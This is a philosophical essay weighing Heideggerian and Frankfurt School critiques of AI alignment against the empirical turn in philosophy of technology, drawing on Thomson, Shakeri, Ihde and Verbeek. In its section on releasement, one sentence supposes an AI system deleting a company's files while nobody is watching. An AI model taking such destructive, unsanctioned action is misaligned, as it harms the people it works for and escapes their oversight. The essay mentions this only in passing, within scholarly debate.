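# The Empirical Turn in Philosophy of Technology and the Critique of AI Alignment as Technological Control

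## What the dispute is about

AI alignment means getting an artificial intelligence system to pursue the aims and keep the limits that its makers or users intend. Some philosophers see it as the latest step in a long modern effort to make everything calculable and controllable. They draw on Martin Heidegger (1889–1976) or on the Frankfurt School, a group of German social theorists that included Max Horkheimer, Theodor Adorno and Herbert Marcuse, who had made similar judgments about the technology of their own day. A later generation, whose work the Dutch philosopher Hans Achterhuis named the "empirical turn", objects to such broad judgments and wants philosophers to study particular technologies in use or in design. Their objection raises the question of whether critics who say the same thing about AI alignment as about a dam have said anything about alignment.

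### Alignment and its methods

Developers build a modern language model by adjusting billions of numbers inside a program until it predicts text well, rather than by writing out its behaviour line by line. The resulting system can do many things that nobody asked for, so alignment covers both aims and limits. An assistant asked to book the cheapest flight should find it (an aim) and should not pay with somebody else's card (a limit). Developers use several alignment methods, often together.

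In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers and mark the ones they prefer. Developers train a second model to predict those preferences, then adjust the first so that the second model scores its answers highly. They use people's preferences in place of an exact definition of a good answer, which nobody has.

Developers can train a system on written principles that describe in ordinary language how it should behave. A model then judges or revises answers using these principles, and its judgments replace some of the human ratings. The AI company Anthropic calls its version constitutional AI.

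Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a trained model. Researchers look for patterns of internal activity that correspond to a concept or a step in a computation, and they can test a finding by altering the pattern and checking whether the output changes.

In case training has failed, people or other programs monitor what a running system writes and does, and they can block an action, withdraw access or shut the system down.

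RLHF, monitoring and interpretability appear to be different activities. RLHF uses raters' preferences to shape a system's habits, while monitoring restricts what the system can do without changing those habits. Interpretability alone restricts nothing. A critic who calls all of these "control" may be right, but needs a definition of the word that covers reading a model's internals as well as switching it off.

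### What "transcendental" means

The critics' main claim is about what makes such techniques possible, and philosophers call claims of that type transcendental. The word in this sense comes from Immanuel Kant's *Critique of Pure Reason*, first published in 1781, which applies it to knowledge that deals less with objects than "with the mode of our knowledge of objects", so far as that mode is possible a priori, or independently of experience. Earlier philosophers had assumed that our knowledge must conform to objects. Kant tried the reverse assumption, that objects must conform to our ways of knowing, and asked which rules experience must follow for anyone to have it.

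Kant's example from everyday thinking is the rule that every change must have a cause. Repeatedly watching one event follow another can lead us to expect the second, but it can't show that the second must follow. Kant concluded that we bring this rule to experience, and that without such rules experience would have no certainty.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transcendental Arguments* gives a fuller example of this reasoning. I can tell the order in which my mental states occurred. I could not do this unless I had experienced lasting things that exist independently of me and change. So such things exist. The first premise is a fact that even a sceptic accepts, the second gives a necessary condition of that fact, and the conclusion is that the condition holds.

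Writers on technology use "transcendental" more loosely. Achterhuis (2002), in *Borgmann, Technology and the Good Life? and the Empirical Turn*, complained that the "classical" philosophers of technology, such as Heidegger, Jacques Ellul and Lewis Mumford, attended more to the "historical and transcendental conditions" of modern technology than to the changes it brought about. Pairing the word with "historical" departs from Kant, whose conditions hold for human experience in any century. On the classical account, the conditions of modern technology took hold at a certain time, and Achterhuis traces the new approach to Francis Bacon and René Descartes.

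The candidates also vary a good deal. In *Reimagining Technology in Technomoral Change*, a short essay defending the older approach, van der Haak lists an approach to reality that reduces the world to resources (Heidegger); capitalism and the dominance of technological rationality (Marcuse); and the self-reinforcing mechanisms of technique (Ellul). Only Heidegger's is much like a Kantian condition. The others look like large social causes, which a historian or sociologist could investigate in the ordinary way.

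The classical philosophers of technology also differed from Kant in a way that matters more for the dispute. They mostly thought that the condition they had found was a danger, and they judged technology by it, whereas Kant did not criticize the world for being causal. A transcendental critique, in the sense that concerns AI, explains technology by what makes it possible and also judges it by that condition. Kant's causal rule applies to a dam and a chatbot alike, and nobody complains that he failed to tell them apart. The complaint starts when a philosopher moves from the condition to a judgment of the things it applies to. Peter-Paul Verbeek, a Dutch philosopher of the empirical turn, located the mistake at exactly this step. In a passage quoted in *Towards a Postphenomenology of Artifacts* (Selinger 2005), he charges that Heidegger and Karl Jaspers replaced technology with the conditions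 that make it possible, and then took their findings about the conditions for findings about "technology itself".

The looser use also faces an old objection to Kant's own arguments. The philosopher Stephan Körner argued that nobody can show that a proposed condition is the only one possible, since other conceptual schemes, perhaps ones we cannot imagine, might work as well, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The same doubt seems fair about technology. Perhaps engineers could build a dam, or align a model, with an understanding of the world quite unlike the one Heidegger describes, and a critic who denies this needs to argue why they could not.

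### Ontic and ontological

Heidegger distinguished ontic claims, which concern particular things and their properties, from ontological claims, which concern what it is for anything to count as a thing of a given kind.

A fountain pen may be blue, weigh twenty grams and leak. These are ontic facts, which anyone can check by looking at the pen and weighing it. What it is for something to be a pen is an ontological question. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Martin Heidegger*, Heidegger's answer is that equipment exists by being available for some activity and by directing its user to other equipment, for example from the pen to the paper, and from the paper to the desk and chair. Weighing pens could not reveal this, and it is equally true of pens that leak, pens that don't, and hammers.

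The same contrast applies to AI. The claim that a model refuses one harmless request in fifty is ontic, and a test could refute it. The claim that we now encounter everything as stock for use is ontological, and it is hard to say which test result would count against it. This partly explains why the two camps so often fail to address each other's claims, with empirical philosophers offering details about a device and Heideggerians replying that they never disputed those details.

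An ontological account need not treat everything alike. Heidegger thought that there are several kinds of being. In *Being and Time* (1927) he discussed mainly three: those of equipment, mere physical objects and human existence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he never offered these as a complete list. The idea of ontology does not rule out a separate account of AI systems, but it is harder to say whether Heidegger's later writing on technology leaves room for one.

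### How the empirical turn arose

Achterhuis, who taught at the University of Twente, was a convert to the empirical turn. He had once followed the French philosopher Michel Foucault, and by his own account the social critic Ivan Illich still "permeated" his thinking in the early 1990s. In 1992 he published *De maat van de techniek* ("The measure of technology"), a volume on six classical thinkers: Günther Anders, Ellul, Arnold Gehlen, Heidegger, Hans Jonas and Mumford. A companion volume on six Americans, *Van stoommachine tot cyborg* ("From steam engine to cyborg"), followed in 1997.

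*American Philosophy of Technology*, the English edition of the companion, appeared in 2001 with "the empirical turn" in its subtitle. In it, Achterhuis and five other Dutch philosophers each wrote a chapter on one American thinker. The six were Albert Borgmann, who wrote on technology and everyday life; Hubert Dreyfus, on the limits of artificial intelligence; Andrew Feenberg, on the social possibilities that technologies open; Donna Haraway, on the cyborg; Don Ihde, on the place of technology in everyday experience; and Langdon Winner, on the politics of technology. Verbeek wrote the chapter on Ihde and later carried Ihde's approach forward in Europe.

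Achterhuis credited the classical thinkers with seeing that technology is more than applied science, and more a form of life than an instrument. But he came to distrust their habit of arguing from texts. Mumford claimed that Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* had become a description of modern society. Achterhuis found that Mumford's evidence consisted of an essay by Huxley himself, forecasts from the Rand Corporation, and a nineteenth-century utopian novel, with no research on how Americans were experiencing the machines around them. Foucault had depicted modern society as a realised Panopticon, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison whose inmates can always be watched. Achterhuis responded by citing a programme of the Dutch Green Left party, according to which a third of the people in the big Dutch cities did not live where they were officially registered.

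One party programme is thin evidence about a whole society, but it is the right sort of evidence against Mumford and Foucault, because whether the state can observe its citizens is an ontic question, one about particular facts. Achterhuis's examples are weaker against Heidegger, whose claim is about how things show up in the first place. Green Left was complaining that the state knew too little about its citizens, and a Heideggerian could reply that this would alarm only people who already think of citizens as items for a register.

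It has never been quite clear who belongs to the empirical turn. *Beyond the Empirical Turn* (Cera 2020), a critical history, gives the turn's conventional starting date as 1984, when Borgmann's main book appeared. But by 2002 Achterhuis had decided that Borgmann was offering "a new coat for the old content of the classical approach", and that Feenberg was the only contributor to a then-recent collection on Borgmann who had broken with that approach. Cera's own list is much longer and includes historians of technology such as Thomas Hughes, as well as Verbeek and the philosopher of engineering Joseph Pitt.

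Peter Kroes and Anthonie Meijers (2000) made a separate call for an empirical turn in their collection *The empirical turn in the philosophy of technology*. Meijers (2016), writing with colleagues in *Editorial Introduction*, later described the book as a plea to turn the field toward the practice of engineering. Philip Brey, one of the Dutch contributors to the 2001 volume, concluded that there had been two empirical turns, and Cera adopts his division. The philosophers around Ihde and Feenberg looked at technology in society, while Kroes, Meijers and Pitt looked at how engineers work and what they make. This second group was also more deeply dissatisfied with the classics. Philosophers taking the social approach to alignment would ask how people's habits and judgments change when they live with a chatbot that RLHF has made agreeable. Those taking the engineering approach would ask what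 the people who build the system count as a good answer and how they decide that the system works.

### Nothing true, or nothing particular

Heideggerians hold that aligning AI belongs to enframing, the modern way in which things show up as resources to order and use. Followers of the Frankfurt School see alignment as part of the spread of instrumental reason, which looks for the best means to given ends without examining the ends. Philosophers of the empirical turn answer that both groups treat technology as a single force with one essence, "Technology with a capital T", and so can't tell one artifact from another. Feenberg, who studied with Marcuse, keeps part of the general critique but insists that users and designers can turn technology to other purposes. Defenders of the older approach, such as Cera, reply that philosophers who study only individual technologies lose sight of the question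 that made their subject philosophical.

Suppose the empirical philosophers are right that a Heideggerian gives the same verdict on a dam, on RLHF and on a monitoring system. The verdict could still be true of alignment, just as it is true that the newest data centre uses electricity even though all the others do too. But the verdict may not be about anything particular to alignment. That is a separate problem from being false, since a claim can also be particular and false. For example, the claim that human raters approve every answer an RLHF-trained model gives to the public is specifically about RLHF, but it is wrong.

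A verdict is discriminating if it changes when the features of the thing judged change. We can test this by asking the critic whether his judgment would change if the public wrote the system's principles instead of the company, or if the power to shut the system down were removed. If no such change would alter his judgment, he has judged something other than the features of alignment. A critique might also discriminate at one level and not at another. It could distinguish alignment from dam-building, for example because alignment works on something that can reply, and still judge all four methods alike.

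The critics can reply that a description may be informative about one thing even if it also fits others. Someone who learns that a whale is a mammal learns something about whales, although dogs are mammals too. Similarly, many people think of alignment as a restraint on technology, and it would be news to them that alignment is itself technological control. But learning that a whale is a mammal is informative because many animals are not mammals. Calling alignment technological control is informative only if the critics can point to things they would not describe that way, preferably including some made with modern tools.

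Showing that the critics' verdict is too general requires different evidence from showing that it is false. Case studies can reveal differences between alignment methods that a general verdict misses, which bears on whether the verdict is specific enough. But listing those differences doesn't show that the verdict is false. That would require showing that alignment does not rest on the condition the critics describe. A verdict that applies equally to interpretability and monitoring doesn't help an engineer choose between them, though it might be a great help to someone deciding whether to build such systems at all.

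## The Heideggerian case against AI control

Heidegger argued in *The Question Concerning Technology* (1954), which discusses dams, airliners and forests, that people want to master technology more urgently the more it seems to escape their control. He thought this wish has the same source as the technology itself. If he was right, people who rush to control AI are strengthening the condition that alarms them. A philosopher and a data scientist have recently applied his argument to AI, and they give different advice.

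### Technology as a means

Heidegger agrees that the common definition of technology, as a means to an end and a human activity, is correct. It fits a radar station or a hydroelectric plant as well as simpler things like a weather vane or a sawmill in a Black Forest valley, since people build all of them to get something done. But he thinks the definition is incomplete because it doesn't explain what a means is.

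Heidegger starts from Aristotle's account of causes. A silver chalice owes its existence to the silver, the shape of a chalice, the religious rite that calls for one, and the silversmith. We now tend to count only the silversmith as a cause, since he makes something happen. On Heidegger's reading of the Greeks, all four share responsibility for the chalice coming into view as a chalice. He concludes that making is a way of bringing things into view, which he calls revealing, and that technology is one kind of revealing.

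Much of the argument depends on this step, and a reader can reasonably question it. One could grant that the silversmith brings a chalice into view and still think that his work consists mainly of causing changes in silver. But the step lets Heidegger ask how things appear to the people who use a technology, as well as what the technology is for.

### The power plant in the Rhine

Heidegger holds that in modern technology, things appear as supplies. A windmill turns only while the wind blows and stores none of the wind's energy. Modern technology instead "challenges" nature (*Herausfordern*, or challenging-forth), meaning that people demand energy from nature that they can extract, store and send wherever they like.

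Heidegger's main example is a hydroelectric plant on the Rhine, which Verbeek later used to argue against him. The pressure of the river turns the turbines, the turbines drive generators, and a network of cables delivers the current on demand. An old wooden bridge had joined the two banks for centuries, and its builders had left the river as it was. Heidegger says that the river is now part of the plant, rather than the plant standing in the river, and that what the river is, a supplier of water power, depends on what the plant is.

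1000-Word Philosophy's *Martin Heidegger on Technology* (2025), an introduction for beginners, explains the contrast in terms of value. At the plant, the water is valued only for energy, while the bridge invites us to contemplate other things about the water, such as its beauty. This simplification is helpful, but Heidegger distrusted the word "value" for reasons that matter to AI alignment. He also anticipated the objection that the Rhine is still a river in a landscape. He replied that perhaps it is, but only as something on call for tour groups that the holiday industry sends there.

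So Heidegger would object to what the river had become for the people around it even if the plant ran perfectly and killed no fish. He does distinguish the plant from the bridge, but his reply about the tourists makes one wonder what a modern person could do beside the Rhine that he would not describe in the same way as the plant.

Heidegger calls what shows up in this way standing-reserve (*Bestand*), meaning stock kept available for further use. An airliner on a runway is an object, but it is there as transport ready to depart, and every part of it has to be ready too. People can also become stock. Heidegger describes a forester who walks the same paths as his grandfather but now works for the timber industry, which supplies the paper mills, which supply the newspapers, which make public opinion available on demand. A company that buys people's ratings of chatbot answers and stores them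 as training data fits the end of that chain well.

Heidegger calls this way of revealing enframing (*Gestell*). Nobody designed it. In *The Question Concerning Technology* he calls modern technology "no merely human doing", because people who set out to order nature are already responding to the way it appears to them. A physicist who treats nature as an object of research, for example, did not decide that it should be one.

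If technology is merely a means, our task is to handle it properly, and we try harder to master it as it seems to "slip from human control". But if technology is also a way of revealing, people who try to master it are treating it as something to secure and keep available, and their remedy belongs to enframing as much as the dam does. Developers align an AI system to do what its users want, when they want it, within limits. On this description, an aligned assistant looks like better standing-reserve than an unaligned one.

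The argument can't apply to every kind of control, however, because Heidegger doesn't object to a miller opening and shutting a sluice or a shepherd controlling a dog. It therefore depends on the further claim that we can control AI only in the modern way, by treating it as something to calculate and dispose of. This claim is plausible for RLHF, which turns human judgments into scores, but less plausible for an off switch, since somebody can use one without calculating anything.

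### Releasement

Heidegger wanted people to think differently about technology, not destroy it. He set out his alternative in the *Memorial Address*, a 1955 speech in his home town of Messkirch in honour of the composer Conradin Kreutzer. He contrasted calculative thinking, which plans and reckons with given conditions to get results, with meditative thinking, which considers what those results mean. He said that we would be at the mercy of technology if we stopped setting meditative thinking against merely calculative thinking.

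Heidegger thought that anyone, not only philosophers, could meditate by dwelling on what is close at hand. Meditation takes practice and patience, and the *Memorial Address* compares it to a farmer waiting to see whether the seed will come up. It leads to releasement (*Gelassenheit*), an attitude of saying both yes and no to technical devices. We use them but remain able to let go of them, because we don't let them determine what matters to us.

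A doctor might use a program that ranks patients by risk and still spend an hour with someone near the bottom of the list. The doctor finds the ranking useful but doesn't take it as the last word on who needs attention. This attitude, releasement, doesn't change the program, so it can do only so much for AI safety. If an AI system deletes a company's files while nobody is watching, no user's attitude will help. Heideggerians can answer that releasement is meant to protect people from coming to think that calculation is the only kind of thinking, which could happen even with perfectly safe machines, and that it was never meant as a safety measure.

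### Thomson on the demand for control

Iain Thomson develops this answer in *Heidegger on Technology's Danger and Promise in the Age of AI* (2025). He had earlier defended Heidegger against the charge of essentialism, and here he asks readers to step back, at least briefly, from the demand to "stop or gain control over these technologies before it is too late".

Thomson finds the same pattern of alarm in the histories of nuclear weapons, gene editing and AI. In 1945 sixty-seven scientists signed Leo Szilard's petition asking President Truman for restraint with the atomic bomb, and the military classified it. In March 2023 nearly 35,000 people signed an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause work on systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and the laboratories carried on. Thomson doesn't blame the signatories. He thinks that the dangerous technologies and the urge to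 fix them immediately both follow from an underlying understanding of what things are, and that similar emergencies will keep coming as long as people don't address it.

He describes how that understanding developed in two stages. From Descartes to Kant, philosophers divided the world into subjects, who confer value, and objects, which have no value of their own. Mastering the objects then seemed the obvious thing to do. Later, people began to apply the techniques of mastery to themselves. According to Thomson, Heidegger, who joined the Nazi party in 1933, first recognised this development in Nazi eugenics. The distinction between subject and object broke down, and everything, including people, became a resource to optimise. Thomson calls the resulting state "subjectivism squared" and traces it to Nietzsche's picture of the world as forces striving against other forces with no aim except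 to keep going. In daily life it takes the form of what Thomson calls the "optimization imperative", a drive to get the most for the least.

Alignment has features of both stages. A developer who sets limits on a system is a subject mastering an object. Collecting thousands of human preferences and optimising a model against them also uses the subjects' own judgments as material. The charge based on the second stage seems to me more interesting, because it applies to RLHF but not to merely restricting what a system can reach.

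Thomson comes closest to discussing alignment in a note on *The Age of AI*, a book by Henry Kissinger, Eric Schmidt and Daniel Huttenlocher, who want people to shape the future with their values. He replies that believing we can and should control the future by imposing our values on it is a large part of the problem. This would count against much alignment research. But Thomson doesn't explain what goes wrong when the value is as plain as not helping anyone make a poison.

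Thomson denies that any of this excuses inaction. A patient may die of the symptoms while the doctors are still looking for the cause, so he wants people to work on the immediate problems and the deeper one together, and he admits that Heidegger paid too little attention to the immediate ones. How much time people have to think about the deeper problem then depends on how close the danger is. Thomson thought that superintelligent AI was "nowhere in the offing", but he was judging the chatbots of 2023 and 2024, and this assessment is now more outdated than the rest of his book.

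Alignment would not remove the danger that worries him most. Following Heidegger, he fears that people could lose the ability to find any meaning in things beyond their usefulness, and then forget they ever had it. He imagines AI systems that instantly write stories to order, with the reader as the hero. The stories might be 70 per cent as good as the best human work. Readers might settle for them, and a system that met its users' wishes perfectly would make settling easier.

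Thomson recommends a "free relation to technology", his version of releasement. He thinks we already have one when we use a microscope to see what we would otherwise have missed, a word processor to work out what we think, or ChatGPT to examine our technological ambitions. He also applies the idea to cheating. Students who see education as a way to get the best-paid job for the least work are being quite rational when they let a chatbot write their essays. Thomson would rather have teachers show them that education develops their abilities than have schools look for a better way to catch them.

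### Shakeri's reading of machine learning

In *The Metaphysics We Train*, Heman Shakeri (2026), who teaches data science at the University of Virginia, applies Heidegger's concepts to the mathematics of machine learning. He calls his reading "an interpretive mapping". He looks for structural parallels between machine learning operations and Heidegger's concepts, but does not claim that the operations literally are what Heidegger described.

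One of his examples is attention, the operation by which a Transformer, the design behind most language models, works out which words bear on which. The model gives each word three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies one word's query by another word's key to get a score for how much the other word should count. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the model uses these weights to blend the values. In symbols, with $d_k$ for the length of a key:

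$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

If three words have scores of 2, 1 and 0 after the division, softmax gives them weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. One word can gain weight only if others lose it.

Shakeri sees a parallel with challenging-forth. The query, as he puts it, demands relevance from the other words on its own terms, and softmax puts every kind of significance on one scale. He is right about the common scale, but the claim about demanding depends largely on his choice of verb, since a query is a list of numbers, and a library catalogue also matches queries to keys. Heidegger's power plant challenges the river because people want to store and distribute its energy, and nothing in the formula corresponds to that purpose.

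His example of averaging is stronger. Many prediction programs learn by minimising squared error, the square of the gap between the prediction and the truth. Suppose half the people who ask a question want a 20-word answer and half want 80 words. The best single prediction by this measure is 50 words, a length nobody wants. It misses everyone by 30, for an average squared error of 900. Predicting 20 would be exactly right for half of them but miss the others by 60, for an average of 1,800.

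Shakeri compares this with what Heidegger called levelling, the reduction of different possibilities to an average. In *Being and Time*, Heidegger attributed levelling to *das Man*, often translated as "the They", the anonymous others whose standards we follow in what we do and think. But squared error is only one option. Shakeri himself mentions mixture density networks, which could predict that half the lengths will fall near 20 and half near 80. Language models mostly learn by a different measure, cross-entropy, which also lets them give each possibility its own probability, though Shakeri warns that it can make them overconfident.

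Thomson thinks RLHF completes the levelling. Developers train the model to satisfy the combined preferences of anonymous workers, and it learns to avoid whatever is odd or abrasive. He says it therefore speaks in "the literal voice of *Das Man*", and that the standard for its answers is the average rater instead of the truth. He adds that the engineers' aims, such as reducing harmful answers, are often legitimate. He quotes a similar complaint from the writer Vauhini Vara, who found ChatGPT's voice "polite, predictable, inoffensive, upbeat".

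However, RLHF doesn't necessarily average preferences the way squared error does. If the same people compare answers of 20, 50 and 80 words, those who like short answers will choose the shorter of any pair and those who like long ones will choose the longer, so each answer will win half its comparisons with each of the others. A model trained to predict the winner without information about who is judging will then give all three the same score. The equal scores hide a difference that matters to every rater, rather than favouring the 50-word answer as a compromise. Shakeri is right that RLHF can level people's preferences, though his example shows a different mechanism.

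A deeper problem is that "the They" and enframing are separate ideas. Heidegger thought that people in every age, including those before modern technology, live partly by anonymous standards. So even if RLHF gives a machine the voice of the They, it doesn't follow that RLHF is part of enframing. Shakeri also goes beyond the interpretive mapping he promised when he calls this voice "literal".

Shakeri is even firmer about methods that seem to improve on all this. In Bayesian machine learning, a program represents uncertainty by assigning probabilities, such as 60 per cent to one reading of a sentence and 40 per cent to another. He accepts that this is an advance, but argues that the program still measures uncertainty within a framework it can't question. Fairness methods minimise a program's errors while keeping the disparity between groups below a set limit, which turns justice into a term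 in a trade-off. Interpretability lets researchers see what influences a model's output, but doesn't address whether calculation was the right approach. In his view, all these methods refine calculation without challenging its primacy, so they remain within enframing.

Interpretability is an awkward case for Shakeri. He argues earlier that a trained network differs from the scientific theories of the past because nobody wrote down its assumptions about the world. Anyone can read and dispute Newton's law that force equals mass times acceleration, whereas a network's assumptions form during training, across billions of numbers. This claim is specific to machine learning and wouldn't apply to a dam. But interpretability researchers are trying to reduce this opacity. If they succeeded, they would change a feature that Shakeri considers important, yet his verdict would stay the same.

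However, he speaks well of procedures that let people contest a decision or have a human review it, and of design that involves the communities affected, because these allow for the possibility that justice requires more than optimisation. His verdict can therefore change when people get a say in a decision, but not when engineers improve the calculation.

### Alignment as a pseudo-problem

Shakeri thinks that no improvement to the calculation could be enough, because AI systems lack what Heidegger called care (*Sorge*). Humans care about their choices because they will die and have to live with the consequences until then, whereas a program has nothing at stake. His example is a medical triage program that cuts costs by denying treatment to expensive patients. Shakeri agrees with the engineer's likely explanation, that somebody gave the program the wrong objective, but adds that it could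 never have stopped to ask whether it should be optimising at all.

Shakeri concludes that we should treat AI as equipment, not as a defective mind. In *Being and Time*, a hammer is most fully itself when the carpenter stops noticing it and gets on with the work. If we see AI this way, Shakeri says, the "Alignment Problem" is a pseudo-problem. We don't have to make a calculator care about human values, and we misunderstand those values if we encode them as targets, because they are not quantities to maximise. We only need to calibrate the instrument so that it reliably serves the particular person responsible for using it. On this view, a chatbot's false statement is a malfunction that engineers can fix with better data and checking, and a human must make any decision that can't be undone.

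Whether the problem disappears depends on what engineers find when they try to calibrate such a system. Heidegger's later work also raises a difficulty for the proposal. The hammer example dates from 1927. By 1954 he thought that regarding technology as an instrument drives people to master it, and equipment that stands ready to serve whoever needs it sounds much like his airliner on the runway. Shakeri can reply that he also recommends releasement, so the user remains free to put the instrument down. That reply makes the user's attitude the main difference between equipment and standing-reserve.

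Thomson and Shakeri agree that machines don't care about anything and that imposing values through technology is a mistake, but they differ over what to do next. Shakeri wants data scientists to investigate who collected their data and on what assumptions, to study cases in which nobody should have optimised, and sometimes to leave a working model undeployed. Engineers could start doing this now. Thomson says little about what engineers should do in their work. He is more concerned with teachers, writers and readers, and he would be wary of any advice whose main appeal was that people could act on it immediately.

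Shakeri and Thomson would probably also disagree about the human who approves a machine's decisions. Shakeri considers that person indispensable because he thinks only someone who can suffer from a mistake should take the risk. He admits that people often optimise as unthinkingly as machines, but a manager who uses an algorithm to set her staff's shifts can at least feel that something is wrong. On Thomson's account, she may not feel this, because she has learned to see her staff and herself as resources. Putting her in charge of the algorithm would then keep a human in control but do nothing to weaken enframing.

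## The objection that one verdict is given on every artifact

Don Ihde dedicated *Technics and Praxis* (1979) to Heidegger's memory. In 2006 he wrote that he had come to regret the dedication, partly because Heidegger had likened the death camps to modern agriculture, and partly because for Heidegger "every technology ended up with exactly the same output or analysis". Ihde titled one chapter of *Heidegger's technologies* (2010) "One Size Fits All". Ginev's (2011) review of that book, also titled *Heidegger's Technologies*, quotes the 2006 remark and describes Ihde's case against Heidegger.

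Philosophers of the empirical turn usually combine this objection with the complaints that Heidegger was too gloomy, that he idealised old crafts, and that he was plainly wrong about some technologies. Any one of these objections could apply to a critic of AI alignment even if the others don't, so it helps to separate them before applying them to anyone.

### Violins and waterwheels

According to Ginev, Ihde's favourite counterexample is musical instruments, which don't fit Heidegger's scheme of enframing and standing-reserve. A violin takes great technical skill to make, but nobody plays one to build up a stock of sound, and the player has to work within the limits of the wood and strings. A streaming service, which stores recordings and delivers them on demand, fits the scheme far better.

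Ihde also thinks that Heidegger's picture suits large industrial plants but can't be extended to electronic technologies or biotechnology. This seems to conflict with his 2006 remark that Heidegger's analysis always comes out the same, since such an analysis could easily be extended to a computer. The two complaints are consistent only if we separate what a Heideggerian would say about a technology from whether it is true. If the analysis gives the same result for everything, we learn nothing particular about violins from it, and if violins are a counterexample, that result is also false of them. Shakeri's reading of machine learning counts a little against Ihde on truth, since Shakeri did find some parallels between language models and Heidegger's concepts. But he found them so readily, in everything from attention to averaging, that his reading also lends some support to Ihde's complaint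 about identical results.

Ihde also attacks Heidegger's distinction between old and modern technology. *What Things Do* (Verbeek 2005) retells this argument and extends it. A peasant who dams a stream to turn a waterwheel and grind wheat also uses the water as a supply of power. Ihde sees only a difference of degree between this and the hydroelectric plant, chiefly that the waterwheel feeds no grid. Verbeek adds the old wooden bridge over the Rhine, which Heidegger had contrasted with the plant. The plant interferes with the river's free flow and the bridge doesn't. But the river also separates two banks, and if that is what matters about it, the bridge has been doing it violence for centuries.

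Ihde then tried the opposite experiment. Another of Heidegger's essays, *Building Dwelling Thinking*, describes an old bridge as bringing together earth, sky, gods and mortals, which Heidegger called the fourfold. Ihde described the Shoreham nuclear power plant on Long Island in much the same style, as a sailor might see it from the water. In his description, its tall silo sets off the sand from the sky and the sea from the shore, and its warm waste water draws the fish. Verbeek mentions that Shoreham never operated, so it can have released little warm water. Ihde's description is closer to parody than to observation, but the parody works because it suggests that the contrast between bridge and power plant comes largely from Heidegger's choice of words.

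If anything, this complaint about selective description counts against the charge that Heidegger judged everything alike, because he distinguishes between artifacts when he admires bridges and deplores power plants, though perhaps on poor grounds. In the same essay, he even makes an exception for a modern highway bridge, which planners laid out for maximum traffic flow. He thinks this bridge also gathers the fourfold, although people no longer notice. Verbeek points out that Ihde misread the passage.

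He then uses the exception against Heidegger. If a bridge keeps its character in every age, it is unclear why a power plant should take its character entirely from the age of enframing. Heidegger could treat both as products of their time, or neither, but either choice would remove the contrast between them.

### One oven, several meanings

Ihde's own view of artifacts rests on multistability, the claim that one artifact can have several stable uses and meanings, so none of them is its essence. His standard illustration, which Selinger mentions, is the Necker cube, a line drawing of a cube that we can see as if from above or from below. Nothing in the lines makes either view the correct one.

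Verbeek gives an example of how this might go for a household object, though he doesn't use Ihde's word for it. He takes it from *Gender and Technology in the Making* (1993), a study of the microwave oven by Cynthia Cockburn and Susan Ormrod. Manufacturers first sold the oven mainly to men, as a gadget, in shops that stocked video recorders and stereos. Once they had saturated that market, they moved it to kitchen appliance shops and aimed it at women, whom they assumed to be less skilled with technology. They also changed the controls. Early users had to set the intensity and duration of the radiation, while later users pressed a button with a picture of a cup of soup. Both ovens heated soup equally well, but manufacturers designed only the earlier one for a technically competent user.

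The oven also encourages people to eat alone, because it is good at heating frozen dishes for one person. It does so only where shops sell such dishes and people are willing to eat them instead of cooking, which is why Verbeek denies that the oven determines anything by itself. His evidence for the change in family life is weaker than his evidence about the controls. It comes from an Oprah Winfrey programme that asked families who had been eating separately to have dinner together every day. Several found this hard, and one father discovered that his son wanted to join the Navy. The programme showed that some families had stopped eating together, but not how much of that was due to microwave ovens rather than, say, working hours or television.

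Still, we would learn none of this from the claim that the oven expresses a technological will to power. A critic who had studied the two designs might distinguish between them, objecting to the picture buttons but not to the dials.

The oven is an imperfect case of multistability because the manufacturers altered it by adding picture buttons, whereas the lines of the Necker cube stay the same while we see it differently. The change in eating habits is a better case, since the same oven can warm a family's leftovers or a single frozen lasagne. It also complicates the idea that a verdict should follow an artifact's features. If Ihde is right, a good verdict may have to change with the use even when every feature stays the same, and an engineer who inspected only the oven would miss that, as would a philosopher who considered only its essence.

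Multistability alone doesn't refute Heidegger, because an artifact's several uses may have something in common. The gadget and the kitchen appliance, for example, both supplied heat at the press of a button. To refute him, a critic has to explain why the common element doesn't settle the matter.

### From the condition to the technology

Verbeek agrees with Feenberg's complaint that Heidegger could not tell electricity from atom bombs, but considers it too weak as it stands. A Heideggerian will reply that he is asking an ontological question, not comparing electricity with atom bombs, and will see the demand for better technologies as one more expression of the wish to control things. A critic therefore has to show what is wrong with Heidegger's reasoning.

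Verbeek uses the term "transcendentalism" for the mistake of treating the conditions that make technology possible as if they were technology itself. He does not object to asking about those conditions, and thinks Heidegger learned something by doing so.

Verbeek's main evidence is Heidegger's discussion of the power plant in the Rhine. Verbeek takes Heidegger to mean that the river must already have appeared as a supply of energy before anyone could think of designing a plant for it, because Heidegger calls the turbines, generators and cables consequences of "the ordering of electrical energy". Most readers will instead take Heidegger to mean that the river became a supplier of water power because engineers built the plant.

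Günther Seubold's detailed 1986 study of technology in Heidegger's work finds the same order of explanation in *What Is Called Thinking?*, where Heidegger writes that we live in the age of the machine because our age is technological, not the other way round. Seubold takes this to mean that nobody could have invented a machine unless nature had already appeared as a web of causes and effects.

The Rhine passage only partly supports Verbeek. Heidegger also says that what the river is now derives from the essence of the power station, which sounds as if the power station came first. Verbeek has to take "essence" to mean enframing, rather than anything about turbines. This seems fair, because Heidegger insists that the essence of technology is nothing technological.

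A good deal depends on which came first. If the plant turns the river into a resource, then a different sort of plant might not, and Heidegger would have to go and look at plants. If the river is a resource before the plant exists, no feature of any plant can make a difference. Verbeek's argument, which he does not number himself, then runs roughly as follows:

1. People can build modern technologies only because things already show up to them as resources to order and control.
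2. This condition is the same for every modern technology.
3. Heidegger describes and judges each modern technology by this condition alone.
4. So he will find the same thing in every modern technology, whatever its features.
5. But the outlook that makes a technology possible does not settle how things show up to the people who use it.
6. Some technologies, when people use them, let them meet other people or the world as more than resources.
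7. So Heidegger leaves out part of what those technologies do, and if he meant his account to be complete, it is false.

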